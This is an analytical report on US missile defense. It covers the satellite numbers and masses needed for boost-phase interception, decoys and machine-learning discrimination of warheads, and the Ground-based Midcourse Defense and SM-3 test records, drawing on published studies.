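The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a faster defense would gain against China. Near Hami, in western China, 110 silos occupy an area about 25 km in radius that extends to 42.45 degrees north. The Pentagon expects China's northern silos to hold solid-fueled missiles of the DF-31 family. No one outside China has published a record of a full burn, and Stein and colleagues assume it lasts 190 seconds. The table applies the formula to interceptors flying at 4 km per second.

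| Release time | Satellites for a 190-second burn | Satellites for a 100-second burn |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 33,000 | 201,000 |
| 30 seconds | 27,000 | 130,000 |
| 15 seconds | 23,000 | 90,000 |
| 0 seconds | 20,000 | 67,000 |

The 45-second figure comes from the American Physical Society's 2003 study. The study assumed that cloud could hide a solid-fueled missile for 30 seconds, until it was about 7 km up, and that the defender would need 15 more seconds to work out its direction. Canavan argued the same year that better satellites could cut the total to 30 seconds. Stein and colleagues think that cutting it to 15 seconds would require a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system, with effectively no time for human decisions.

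Such automation is the most direct contribution AI could make to a boost-phase defense. Cutting the release time from 45 to 15 seconds would reduce the number of satellites needed by about 10,000, or 30 percent. But even a defense that reacted instantly would need about 20,000, nearly twice as many as SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation in orbit. Those 20,000 would provide one shot at each missile from one field. China's Yumen field has another 120 silos a few hundred kilometers away, so if both fields launched at once, the defense would need many of the same interceptors for both.

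China could also cancel this gain by shortening its missiles' burn time. The formula depends on the difference between burn time and release time, so each second China removes from the burn offsets a second the defender has saved, and the defender can save at most the 45 seconds it started with. A missile that burned for 160 seconds would cancel the entire gain, and one that burned for 100 seconds would raise the requirement to 90,000 even against the faster defense.

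The table probably understates the number of interceptors needed, because the formula leaves out the time they take to accelerate. If they accelerate at 15 g, the rate Wright assumes, the number grows by about a fifth for a 190-second burn with a 45-second release time, and by nearly two-fifths for a 100-second burn with a 15-second release time.

Other published estimates differ mainly because they set the defense different tasks:

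- Scoles (2026), in *How Golden Dome’s space-based missile interceptors would work*, reports a calculation by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute. About 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of any point on Earth, enough for one missile. The Congressional Budget Office needed 7,800 for ten missiles launched almost together.
- Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, calculates that 4,000 interceptors could in theory defend the continental United States against one solid-fueled missile, and 40,000 against ten. This allows 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.
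- Two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now*, put the requirement for a full Russian or Chinese attack at hundreds of thousands.

Allowing time for a human decision also increased the number of interceptors needed in a 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences. According to Williams and Dahlgren's comparison, the requirement against solid-fueled missiles from North Korea and Iran was 1,100 interceptors if the defense fired as soon as it could, and 2,200 if it waited another 30 seconds.

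### Why the satellites are heavy

A faster interceptor reaches farther, so fewer are needed. At 6 km per second and a 15-second release time, the number needed for Hami falls from 23,000 to about 10,000. But higher speed requires more propellant, some of it just to carry the rest.

Wright worked through this for Brilliant Swarms, a proposed constellation of 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing only 40 to 80 kg each. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton announced it in March 2025, and one of the presenters was Trey Obering, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency. The company said the satellites could hit missiles before they released decoys or multiple warheads.

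Wright assumes a solid-fueled missile with a range of 10,000 km that burns for 180 seconds. Satellites detect it reliably about 30 seconds after launch, and after 45 seconds the defense can calculate where to send an interceptor. If someone then takes 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, the interceptor leaves 75 seconds after the missile's launch. It has to strike about 5 seconds before burnout, since a missile that lost thrust only 4 seconds early would still fly about 8,000 km, far enough to reach the northwestern United States from North Korea. The interceptor therefore has 130 seconds to fly if it is fired immediately, and 100 seconds if the decision takes 30.

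At the end of that flight, the kill vehicle has to correct its course and collide with an accelerating target. Wright estimates that its sensors, thrusters, electronics and frame weigh about 30 kg without propellant or tanks. Several earlier studies agree that it must be able to change its velocity by 2.5 km per second while homing. The rocket equation gives the propellant this takes:

starting mass / final mass = e^(ΔV / V_e)

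Here ΔV is the change in velocity and V_e is the exhaust speed, about 2.9 km per second for these thrusters. The ratio is e^0.86, or about 2.4. Tanks, leftover fuel and the propellant that keeps the vehicle pointed correctly raise it to about 3.2, so the 30 kg vehicle weighs about 95 kg when fueled. That already exceeds the weight of the heaviest satellite Booz Allen described.

The 95 kg vehicle is the payload of a larger rocket, which pushes it out of orbit toward the missile, and the same equation applies to that rocket. The protective life jacket adds 40 percent to the weight of the interceptor. The speed the rocket needs depends on the spacing of the satellites. Booz Allen described groups of five, each of which would guard a circle with a radius of about 950 km. Wright also tried a more favorable arrangement, in which 2,000 single satellites each guard a circle with a radius of about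 500 km. The table gives the resulting mass of one satellite.

| Arrangement and deadline | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of five, hit before burnout | 19,900 kg | impossible at 15 g |
| Groups of five, hit within 30 seconds after burnout | 2,620 kg | 10,900 kg |
| Single satellites, hit before burnout | 855 kg | 2,490 kg |
| Single satellites, hit within 30 seconds after burnout | 500 kg | 745 kg |

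In the single-satellite arrangement, allowing 30 seconds for human judgment nearly triples the weight of each satellite needed to hit a missile before burnout. The total weight of 2,000 satellites rises from about 1,700 tons to 5,000 tons. By weight alone, launching them would take about 285 flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket instead of about 100. Over much of the sky, this constellation would have only one interceptor within reach. Having five within reach of each point would take 10,000 satellites.

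Lighter satellites would leave gaps in coverage. Wright calculates that 2,000 satellites of 240 kg each (three times Booz Allen's upper figure) would cover less than a quarter of the sky at 45 degrees latitude in the single-satellite arrangement, even with no decision time. He argues that partial coverage is useless in practice because an attacker can track the satellites and launch through the gaps. A state retaliating under attack might have less freedom to choose when to launch, but with most of the sky uncovered, it would seldom have to wait more than a few minutes for a gap.

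### Whether AI tracking could let the defense fire earlier

Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that "advanced tracking" with AI would let Brilliant Swarms fire very early. Wright doubts that this would help, even if it is possible. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile moves less than 10 km in height and distance. The defender still knows little about its type or destination and, with so few interceptors in position, could waste one on a missile that threatens nobody. By 75 seconds, the missile has traveled about 70 km and dropped its first stage, which shows whether it uses solid or liquid fuel.

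Firing earlier also makes the intercept point less certain, so the kill vehicle needs more fuel to correct its course. According to Wright's equations, firing at 30 seconds instead of 45 would cut the 855 kg satellite to about 680 kg if nothing else changed. But if the greater uncertainty raised the kill vehicle's maneuvering requirement from 2.5 to 3 km per second, the satellite would weigh about 900 kg, more than before.

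His objection is strongest when the missing information concerns turns the missile has not yet made. A missile first rises almost vertically, then turns toward its target, and may turn again. No computer can determine these later turns from the first few seconds of tracking data. Williams and Dahlgren also treat this as a fundamental limit on tracking, although they think small improvements are possible.

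AI has more to offer in detection. Some infrared sensors work through cloud, but they also pick up bright clutter from the ground. Earlier studies concluded that separating a missile's plume from this clutter would take tens of seconds or be impossible. Machine-learning systems have become much better at recognizing faint patterns against messy backgrounds, so that conclusion may be out of date.

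AI could also eliminate the 30 seconds allowed for a human decision. That would save more time than any likely improvement in sensors, but a government would have to let software fire at a rocket within a minute of its launch. Lamb warns that such a system would be more likely to fire by mistake. Stein and colleagues think it might attack peaceful space launches or the small sounding rockets that scientists use to study the upper atmosphere.

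### How an attacker could respond

Shortening the burn weakens a boost-phase defense the most. Stein and colleagues cite a report to the Fletcher panel that found a solid-fueled ICBM could burn out in 60 seconds while losing less than 20 percent of its payload. On Wright's timeline, an interceptor would then have ten seconds to fly. A state would need time to design, test and build such missiles, and they would have to carry fewer or lighter warheads. But the defender would need years to put thousands of satellites in orbit, and the attacker could watch them going up.

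A state can also fire many missiles at once from one place. At a release time of 30 seconds, the absentee ratio for Hami is about 250, so the defender needs about 250 more satellites for each missile added to the salvo. Most of those satellites will be over oceans or other countries when the missiles fly. Concentrating the launches in a small area favors the attacker, because fewer satellites can reach a small area than can reach some part of a large one.

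An interceptor that hits the bus can normally destroy every warhead still attached to it. If each warhead has its own small motor instead, the interceptor must hit the missile before the last main stage burns out, or it can destroy only one of the warheads. Russia tested such an arrangement in 2017. The extra motors reduce the payload, but Stein and colleagues expect a state worried about space-based interceptors to accept the reduction.

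An attacker could also use decoys in the boost phase, launching cheap rockets with crude guidance and no warheads that the defense could not tell from real missiles before it had to fire. Canavan thought boosters were hard to imitate because their exhaust is bright and complex. A decoy with a real motor of the right size would avoid that problem but cost more. A faster, more automatic defense is easier to fool because it fires on less evidence. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could even wear down a constellation in peacetime by regularly launching sounding rockets that burn like the first stage of a DF-31. Dimming the plume of a real missile looks less promising, since American warning satellites could already track jet aircraft on afterburner in the 1980s.

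Finally, the attacker can destroy the satellites. They follow predictable paths at low altitude, and a small rocket from the ground can reach them without going into orbit. Speed (1990), in *ASATs vs Brilliant Pebbles*, a study from Livermore, estimated the cost of such an attack and found that if the satellites had no defenses, the exchange would favor the attacker by at least 40 to 1 in a general war and by 4 to 1 in a slow war of attrition. Speed also examined maneuvering, decoy satellites and defensive rockets, and found none of them clearly economical. Stein and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite weapons China and Russia have tested probably cost much more than the ones he assumed. The concept's supporters also saw the risk, and Canavan (1991), in *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability*, listed Brilliant Pebbles among the satellites most at risk in the near term.

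An attacker only has to open a hole in the constellation over its launch sites for a few minutes. It could do this with anti-satellite rockets or by jamming the links that satellites use to coordinate. It could also fire its silo missiles first to draw interceptors away from a point farther along the satellites' path, then launch mobile missiles from there. A nuclear explosion in orbit would immediately damage satellites within its line of sight, and would damage others over time by adding radiation to the belts they fly through.

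Some of these methods are less useful than others to a state that has already absorbed a first strike. Anti-satellite rockets, jammers and carefully timed launches depend on crews and communications that the first strike would have tried to destroy. Fast-burning motors and separate propulsion for each warhead are built into the missile, so they work as long as the missile does.

A first strike would also leave fewer missiles to intercept. Suppose only ten of Hami's 110 missiles survived. With a 190-second burn and a 30-second release time, the formula gives about 2,500 satellites, or 5,000 for two shots at each missile. Starlink already has twice that many satellites. If the surviving missiles burned out in 100 seconds, the figures would be about 12,000 and 24,000.

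### The case for looking again

Williams and Dahlgren give a measured defense of boost-phase interception. They note that many of the classic studies' assumptions date from 2012 or earlier, and that the studies' results differ for reasons that are sometimes hard to find. Three of the studies assumed nearly identical interceptors and a similar mission against liquid-fueled missiles, yet arrived at 240, 368 and 700 satellites. Part of the difference came from the missiles' assumed burn time, which was 240 seconds in the study that arrived at 700 satellites and 300 seconds in the other two.

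They also question the requirement, used in several studies, that the interceptor hit the missile before burnout. Accepting a hit up to 100 seconds later makes every other requirement easier to meet. Wright's table supports them: with time for a decision included, allowing 30 seconds after burnout reduces the mass of the single satellite from 2,490 kg to 745 kg. Allowing a later hit is safest against missiles that release their warheads slowly, but a rival with reason to worry about interception would try not to build such missiles.

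Lighter components would also help, because an interceptor's weight is proportional to that of its kill vehicle. Halving the 30 kg of hardware would halve the total weight the defender has to launch. Better design tools, including AI, might make some of those savings possible. Wright sees limits, because the optics must be large enough to gather light from a dim target after burnout and the thrusters must deliver 15 g in the last ten seconds. A vehicle that only attacks burning missiles could leave out about 3 kg of sensors, but the lightest suitable set of thrusters he found on the market weighs about 13 kg. The defender would still need just as many satellites, because the number depends on speed and time, not weight.

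Better coordination among interceptors could also improve the defense. Canavan estimated that interceptors choosing their own targets would perform only a few percent worse than coordinated ones at first, but perhaps 30 percent worse later. Software that assigned targets well despite broken communications could recover much of that loss, but it could not increase the number of interceptors in range.

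Williams and Dahlgren do not endorse a shield against Russia or China. They call even a limited constellation a considerable engineering and financial undertaking, and say its survival would be a primary concern against a major power. For the near term, they prefer putting interceptors on long-endurance drones near North Korea. In their simulations, 4 km per second interceptors fired from a drone about 100 km northeast of the country could hit a missile bound for Los Angeles between 125 and 142 seconds after launch. Such drones would add a layer of defense against a small arsenal but would not affect Russia's or China's ability to retaliate.

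### What lasers would change

A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, so a laser could use nearly all of the burn time that remains after detection. It could also engage several missiles in turn. Canavan argued in 1990 that faster missiles and denser launch areas would therefore reduce the effectiveness of directed-energy weapons much less than that of interceptors.

Lasers would still have an absentee ratio, because their satellites would also orbit and could fire only at targets in view and close enough to damage. A beam must also stay on one spot for several seconds to heat and weaken the missile's casing. Solid-fueled missiles have thick walls to contain the burning propellant, so disabling one can take up to eight times as much energy per unit of area as disabling a liquid-fueled missile. They are also faster, which helps them defeat interceptors and gives a laser less time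 to destroy them.

Laser power remains the main obstacle. The Airborne Laser, a chemical laser that the United States mounted in an aircraft, never reached the 3-megawatt class that planners had assumed. Solid-state lasers, which run on electricity, had reached several hundred kilowatts by 2022. Williams and Dahlgren judged that year that no laser was close to meeting the requirements for long-range boost-phase interception, and that weight and power limits would be even tighter in space.

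## Analyses of decoys and of machine learning for telling them from warheads

Once a missile has got past any boost-phase defense, the defender has much more time to aim at its warhead but must first identify it among many objects, a task engineers call discrimination. According to the American Physical Society, a 2012 National Academies study concluded that no practical missile defense could avoid this problem and that it was the most formidable one in midcourse defense. Machine learning seems well suited to discrimination because it is good at sorting faint signals into categories.

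### Why light decoys keep pace with heavy warheads

A balloon and a warhead follow the same path in space because gravity accelerates all objects equally, whatever their mass, and almost no other force acts on them there. In air, drag slows an object at the rate

a = ρ × v² × C × A / (2 × m)

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, C a number that depends on its shape, A its frontal area and m its mass. A half-kilogram balloon with the size and shape of a 500 kg warhead would slow down 1,000 times as fast. But ρ is practically zero for most of an ICBM's flight, so there is almost no drag on either object.

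Even without decoys, the defender would have to tell the warhead from the spent upper stage, scraps of insulation and bits of unburned fuel that fly along with it. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), the public summary of a classified report, describes how Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and how the debris and wobbling flight unintentionally hampered the Patriot defense.

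### How an attacker can hide a warhead

The simplest decoy is a balloon of aluminized plastic that reflects radar and gives off heat much as a warhead does. An attacker can also use antisimulation, which means making the warhead look like a decoy, by enclosing it in a balloon and releasing it among empty ones. The balloons do not have to match, because if each has a different shape, coating and temperature, the defender has no standard appearance to look for. A large enough balloon also makes it hard for a kill vehicle to hit the warhead inside.

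An attacker can make a warhead harder for a kill vehicle's infrared homing sensors to detect by enclosing it in a shroud, a thin shell cooled with liquid nitrogen to about 77 kelvin (−196 °C). By Planck's law, a surface that cold emits about a million times less infrared at a wavelength of 10 micrometers than one at room temperature. Because brightness falls with the square of distance, a sensor would have to come about 1,000 times closer to detect it. The shell would also reflect heat from the Earth, which would reduce this advantage. Coatings can have a milder effect. In *Space-to-ground infrared camouflage with radiative heat dissipation* (2025), researchers attached a coated sample to a warm satellite model outdoors. A long-wave infrared camera recorded 45.5 °C for the model and 21.0 °C for the sample, almost the same as the sky behind it.

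Other countermeasures work against radar:

- Chaff is a cloud of thin wires that reflect radar waves. A wire reflects best at about half the radar's wavelength, so the attacker needs pieces about 1.5 cm long against a 10 GHz radar and about 35 cm long against an early-warning radar near 430 MHz.
- Jammers drown out the radar's echo with noise or transmit false echoes. *Recognition of Micro-Motion Jamming Based on Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Network* (2023) describes jammers that can imitate the small frequency shifts a moving object produces, which gives a false target a false motion.
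- A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a region of ionized gas more than 400 km across. Pentagon research in 1963 found that even much smaller and thinner regions gave some radars average position errors of 4 km. Higher-frequency radars might still track objects behind the gas, but would have more trouble telling them apart.

*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) argues that any country able to build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead can develop countermeasures against interceptors that destroy their targets by hitting them.

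### What sensors can and cannot measure

A radar measures an object's distance, its speed toward or away from the radar, and the strength of its echo. If the radar transmits over a wide enough band of frequencies, it can also measure the object's length. Spinning and wobbling shift the echo's frequency slightly, so the radar can detect those motions. An infrared sensor measures brightness, and comparing the brightness at two wavelengths gives an estimate of temperature. None of these measurements gives mass directly, so the defender has to infer it from how the object moves or cools.

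A spinning warhead's axis usually traces a slow cone, like the axis of a tilted top. This motion is called precession, and its rate is

precession rate = (I₃ / I₁) × ω / cos θ

where ω is the spin rate around the long axis, θ is the tilt of that axis, and I₃ and I₁ measure how the object's mass is distributed around its long axis and across it. The total mass cancels out of the ratio. A light decoy with the same proportions therefore precesses exactly as the warhead does.

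Researchers make different assumptions about how decoys move. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* (2021) models them as tumbling like debris, while *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (2022) models them as precessing like warheads. Either assumption could be right, because the attacker decides whether to spin the decoys. A classifier trained only on tumbling decoys might label every spinning one a warhead.

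Temperature is more revealing, because a balloon's plastic film warms and cools far faster than a warhead's heat shield as they pass between sunlight and shadow. A heat shield 1 cm thick stores roughly 400 times as much heat per unit of area as film 25 micrometers thick. An attacker can respond by putting a small heater in each balloon, or by enclosing the warhead in a balloon too, so that the sensor measures the same kind of film on every object. The defender would then have to detect any heat that leaks from the warhead.

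The current American kill vehicle detects objects as points of light about a minute before impact, but it is too far away to resolve them until the last few seconds. Before that, its computer has only the brightness of each point and how that brightness changes. The vehicle's optics are 20 cm wide, according to Wright. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, optics that size can distinguish details a meter apart only within about 16 km, which a vehicle closing at 10 km per second covers in less than two seconds.

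### The physicists' 2025 assessment

The American Physical Society's study group chose a small threat to show how hard even that would be to stop. It considered a North Korean attack within 15 years, with either one ICBM or ten launched less than a minute apart. It assumed that each missile would carry one non-maneuvering warhead and whatever countermeasures North Korea might be able to use. It excluded Russia and China, whose forces it expected to be much harder to stop.

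Nobody has published the details of North Korea's countermeasures. The group relied on well-established physics and on a 1999 American intelligence assessment that new missile powers would have balloons, chaff and jammers by the time they flight-tested ICBMs. North Korea has since shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could produce fragments with radar echoes like a warhead's. In June 2024 it tested what it described as three warheads and a decoy on one missile, but the test probably failed.

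The group rated the capabilities of current American systems as low, now and for the next 15 years, but said the Ground-based Midcourse Defense might stop a few missiles with simple countermeasures. The system would quickly run out of interceptors against missiles with better ones. Putting several kill vehicles on each interceptor, as the United States plans to do, would let the system attack more objects but would not help it choose among them. The study's chair and one of its co-chairs applied this judgment to Golden Dome in the Union of Concerned Scientists assessment and called such a comprehensive system "almost certainly technically infeasible."

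The low rating is partly due to choices the Pentagon could reverse. The National Academies had recommended several high-resolution X-band radars along the likely flight paths, with continuous data links to the kill vehicle. The Pentagon instead built a radar in Alaska that uses a longer wavelength and so gives less detail. Its one large X-band radar for telling warheads from decoys sits on a floating platform and has such a narrow field of view that it cannot follow several missiles at once. A country with much faster research and production could fix these shortcomings in less than 15 years.

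Better equipment might not be enough. JASON, which had access to classified information, concluded that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill could in principle field countermeasures that the defense could not handle at reasonable extra cost. It also wrote that much remained to be learned about how practical and effective countermeasures would be.

### The evidence that decoys are hard to get right

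CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* argues that critics of missile defense have underestimated how hard it is to build countermeasures that work. By 1978 the United States had spent more than $1.9 billion, or $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars, on its main program for getting warheads past defenses. Developing chaff took almost a decade. The Navy's first package for its Polaris missiles could not have defeated the defense around Moscow, because the chaff and jammers used the wrong frequencies and the decoys were too small for the Soviet radars to detect. Soviet engineers had trouble too. According to the designer of the defense they were testing against, its operators could pick out inflatable decoys in 1961, and a new pattern of radar pulses defeated a jammer.

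An attacker also has to find out whether its decoys work. Full flight tests are expensive, and the defender may be able to watch them. CSIS points out that even a successful decoy can become obsolete when the defender updates its software, and that the attacker may never learn of the change. Better AI would increase the attacker's uncertainty by letting the defender update its software more often.

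This argument is strongest against a small state that has never built a missile defense of its own to test against. Russia has worked on countermeasures since the 1950s. Peters, a supporter of missile defense, expects that North Korean and Iranian countermeasures may eventually rival Russia's or China's in sophistication. The American Physical Society notes that ground tests, which outsiders cannot observe, might be adequate for balloons that enclose warheads.

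A state that distrusts its decoys may choose another way to get past a defense. In 1969 the US Air Force concluded that sending only real warheads was "the least risky approach" against a sophisticated defense. Another option is to send a weapon partway around the Earth at about 120 km altitude. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* calculates that such a weapon could pass beneath the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, and that early-warning radars would detect it from perhaps 1,000 km away instead of 4,000 to 5,000 km.

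### What machine learning has achieved so far

Engineers have proposed AI for this task for decades. Sloggett wrote in *A Real Time Ai Approach To Discrimination* (1989) that defenses against shorter-range nuclear missiles needed a robust and adaptive way to pick out warheads. The Missile Defense Agency now has software called Advanced Object Classification, which includes 37 algorithms, uses some machine learning, and requires no change to the early-warning radars it serves. In DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification*, officials describe plans for a version with a threat database that the government could reconfigure without going back to the developer.

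Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*, trained a neural network to classify objects in space that appear from the ground as points of light with changing infrared brightness. They simulated cones, cylinders and other shapes that precessed or tumbled, and calculated how sunlight and the Earth would heat each surface and how bright the object would appear over 80 seconds. The network was trained on 56 viewing trajectories and then sorted objects on 12 new ones into eight classes. It was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 69 percent with heavy noise, which was not in the training data. It mostly confused objects with similar shapes or motions, and decoy designers try to create that similarity.

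A classifier with 86 percent accuracy would save many interceptors but would not protect a country. Suppose it were that accurate on both warheads and decoys, and faced 300 warheads with nine decoys each. It would identify 258 of the warheads and mistake 378 decoys for warheads. The defender would fire at 636 objects instead of 3,000, but 42 warheads would arrive without being fired at. The defender could reduce that number by also firing at objects less clearly identified as decoys, but this would use more interceptors.

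Results from other experiments depend heavily on the examples used for training and testing. *Classification and Recognition Method of Non-Cooperative Objects Based on Deep Learning* (2024) reports accuracy of up to 100 percent on laser echoes measured in a laboratory. Its simulations used a spinning cube, cone and ellipsoid, which differ from one another much more than a warhead differs from a good decoy. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compares a neural network with a standard method for detecting groups of objects by radar. The network did worse until the researchers added distorted and empty signals to its training data. It then did better overall, although the standard method still detected more of the weakest echoes.

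Combining sensors can help more than improving the analysis of one. If one object in ten is a warhead, the odds that a given object is a warhead are 1 to 9. If a warhead is five times as likely as a decoy to produce the radar signal observed, the odds rise to 5 to 9, a probability of 36 percent. An independent infrared reading that favors a warhead by the same factor raises them to 25 to 9, or 74 percent. The current system has limited ability to combine the kill vehicle's infrared data with radar data from elsewhere. JASON recommended removing bottlenecks in the flow of information and adding sensors on drones near the radars. AI could help align and interpret the combined data in time to use them.

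More accurate probabilities also help the defender assign interceptors. Suppose there are ten objects, one of them a warhead, and four interceptors that each hit 80 percent of the time. If all the objects look alike, no assignment gives more than a 32 percent chance of destroying the warhead. If sensor data indicate a 50 percent chance that one object is the warhead, the best assignment is to fire two interceptors at it and one at each of two others, which raises the chance of destroying the warhead to 57 percent. A computer can find the best assignment almost instantly here, and AI might help when there are hundreds of warheads and thousands of decoys.

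### The limit that better processing cannot remove

A classifier can tell warheads from decoys only by differences that its sensors detect. If both produce the same signals equally often, an object that had a 10 percent chance of being the warhead before a measurement still has a 10 percent chance afterward. A more intelligent system would reach this result faster but would have no better basis for choosing.

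Most decoys would match warheads less closely than that. The share of warheads any classifier flags can exceed the share of decoys it flags by at most one minus the overlap between warhead and decoy signals. At 90 percent overlap, a classifier that flags 99 percent of warheads must also flag at least 89 percent of decoys. At 50 percent overlap, it must flag at least 49 percent of decoys.

Current systems probably fall short of these limits, and AI could bring them closer by finding patterns that engineers have missed. Further improvement would require new measurements. AI might help design sensors or decide where to point them, but the defender would still have to build them and get them close enough to the objects.

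### Training on weapons the enemy keeps secret

A learned classifier needs real examples, which a rival can keep secret. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that countries might also manipulate their missile tests to poison the data. For instance, a country could make its decoys tumble whenever foreign radars were watching, then spin them in a war. A classifier trained on those tests would learn the wrong rule, and its high scores on the same data would make its owner overconfident.

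Simulation can supply millions of examples without data from the enemy. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* (2022) uses artificial radar signatures, and Wang and colleagues used only simulated data. Simulations model motion and heat well, but their designers still have to guess what shape, coating and spin the enemy will choose. Government auditors found in 2018 that the Missile Defense Agency had developed its own threat models, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated. In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office judged that missile defense simulations still did not represent countermeasures, debris and electronic attack realistically enough.

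More varied sensors would force the attacker to match more properties at once. The head of the Missile Defense Agency told senators in May 2025 that the agency was building a prototype satellite to help tell warheads from decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Deploy Discriminating Space Sensor for Ballistic Threat*. Distance is again an obstacle, because a satellite would need a mirror about 12 meters wide to resolve a one-meter object from 1,000 km away at a wavelength of 10 micrometers. The United States canceled an earlier tracking constellation in 2013, partly because its satellites would have been too far away to provide useful data for discrimination.

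The defender could also watch the missile release its payload. If a 1,000 kg bus pushes out a 500 kg warhead at 1 meter per second, the bus recoils at half a meter per second. If it pushes out a half-kilogram balloon at the same speed, it recoils at half a millimeter per second. The difference would reveal which object was heavy even if the two looked identical, and software could look for the recoil in noisy tracking data. The attacker could hide the recoil by firing the bus's thrusters at the same moment or releasing everything behind chaff.

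The defender would also need a sensor that can see the release when it happens. Wright puts burnout at an altitude of about 200 km for a typical solid-fueled missile, and the release can follow within seconds. A radar at sea level can observe an object at that altitude only from within about 1,600 km. Ships and bases near Japan could therefore observe a North Korean release if they survived the opening attack, but a release over western China would be below their horizon, and observing it would require satellites.

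## Flight tests and wartime interceptions

Evidence of how well interceptors perform comes from about 25 years of test flights over the Pacific and from Iran's missile attacks since 2024. The tests were few and scripted, but they used the American system that would be used against an ICBM. Defenders have taken hundreds of shots at Iran's missiles in combat, though these were slower than ICBMs and carried conventional warheads.

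### The system in Alaska and California

Infrared satellites and two radars in Japan would detect a North Korean launch within a minute. They would alert larger tracking radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland, and fire control software would combine the tracks to calculate where an interceptor could meet the warhead. Each Ground-based Midcourse Defense interceptor costs about $70 million, according to the American Physical Society, and accelerates its kill vehicle to about 7.2 km per second. The kill vehicle compares incoming infrared signals with a stored description of the expected warhead, picks one object and steers into its path.

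President George W. Bush ordered the system into service by 2004. To meet that deadline, the Pentagon waived its usual rule that a weapon must succeed in flight tests before it is bought, and most of the interceptors were placed in silos before any of the same design had hit a target. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* lists three versions of the kill vehicle in the 2019 fleet: 20 of the oldest, 16 of the second and eight of the newest. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that rocket motor problems delayed the replacement, called the Next Generation Interceptor, by 18 months. Its first flight test is due in 2029.

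Operators plan to fire four or five interceptors at each object because a single shot is unreliable and they cannot reliably check whether the first one worked. Firing once, checking the result and firing again only if necessary would save interceptors, but the Missile Defense Agency has never tested the system that way.

### Twenty attempts, eleven hits

Between 1999 and December 2023 the agency tried to destroy a target 20 times and succeeded 11 times, by the American Physical Society's count. Some attempts failed only at the last step. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Early Christmas Present* reported that in a December 2010 test the sensors worked as planned and the interceptor launched and released its kill vehicle, which then missed the target.

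Only two targets flew at intercontinental range, and the system hit both:

- In May 2017 an interceptor from California destroyed an ICBM-class target for the first time. The agency's director said afterward that the test had replicated a real threat, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*.
- In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors, about 50 seconds apart, at one target from Kwajalein Atoll. Wasserbly, in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*, describes this as the system's first salvo. The first interceptor hit the warhead, and the second hit a piece of what was left.

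The most recent known intercept test, on 11 December 2023, used an intermediate-range target dropped from an aircraft over the ocean. The interceptor hit it after burning only two of its three stages, which lets the system engage a missile sooner. In June 2025 the new radar in Alaska tracked a live ICBM-like target for the first time, but computers simulated the interception.

The testers made these flights easier than a real attack would be. They knew when the target would fly, and in every successful test they picked a time when the sun would light it brightly against a dark sky. Some tests included decoys, but these were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the kill vehicle to look for that difference. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. The system has never faced more than one attacking missile at a time.

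### What so few tests can establish

If the 20 tests were independent trials with the same chance of success, the best estimate of the hit rate is 55 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 32 to 77 percent. Its lower end is the rate at which 11 or more hits would happen 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 11 or fewer would.

That range matters greatly when a defender fires salvos. The table assumes ten warheads without decoys, four interceptors fired at each, and independent misses.

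| True hit rate per interceptor | Chance that a given warhead survives four shots | Chance of stopping all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 21% | 9% |
| 55% | 4% | 66% |
| 77% | 0.3% | 97% |

The test record is consistent both with a defense that almost always stops all ten missiles in a simple attack and with a defense that usually lets at least one through. Supporters can reasonably object that many of the failures involved older designs. The three most recent tests all succeeded, but so few tests give a confidence interval for the success rate of 29 to 100 percent. For the two tests against intercontinental targets alone, the lower bound is 16 percent.

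Fourteen consecutive hits would show, with 95 percent confidence, that an interceptor works at least 80 percent of the time. A near-perfect defense would need about 8,500 consecutive successes to show that it would let through no more than one warhead in 2,850, the rate required against an attack of 300. At today's price of $200 million to $300 million each, those tests would cost at least $1.7 trillion. The Navy, by comparison, flew its Trident II missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and still flies about five a year.

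*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, from the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), concludes that the system has shown that it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided all its sensors are working.

### The ship-launched SM-3

Congress ordered a test against a target of intercontinental range to find out whether the Navy's SM-3 could add a second layer of defense. On 16 November 2020, the destroyer USS John Finn, northeast of Hawaii, fired an SM-3 Block IIA that destroyed the target's warhead. The result was impressive because the SM-3 Block IIA was built to stop slower missiles. The Navy could eventually deploy hundreds of these interceptors at sea.

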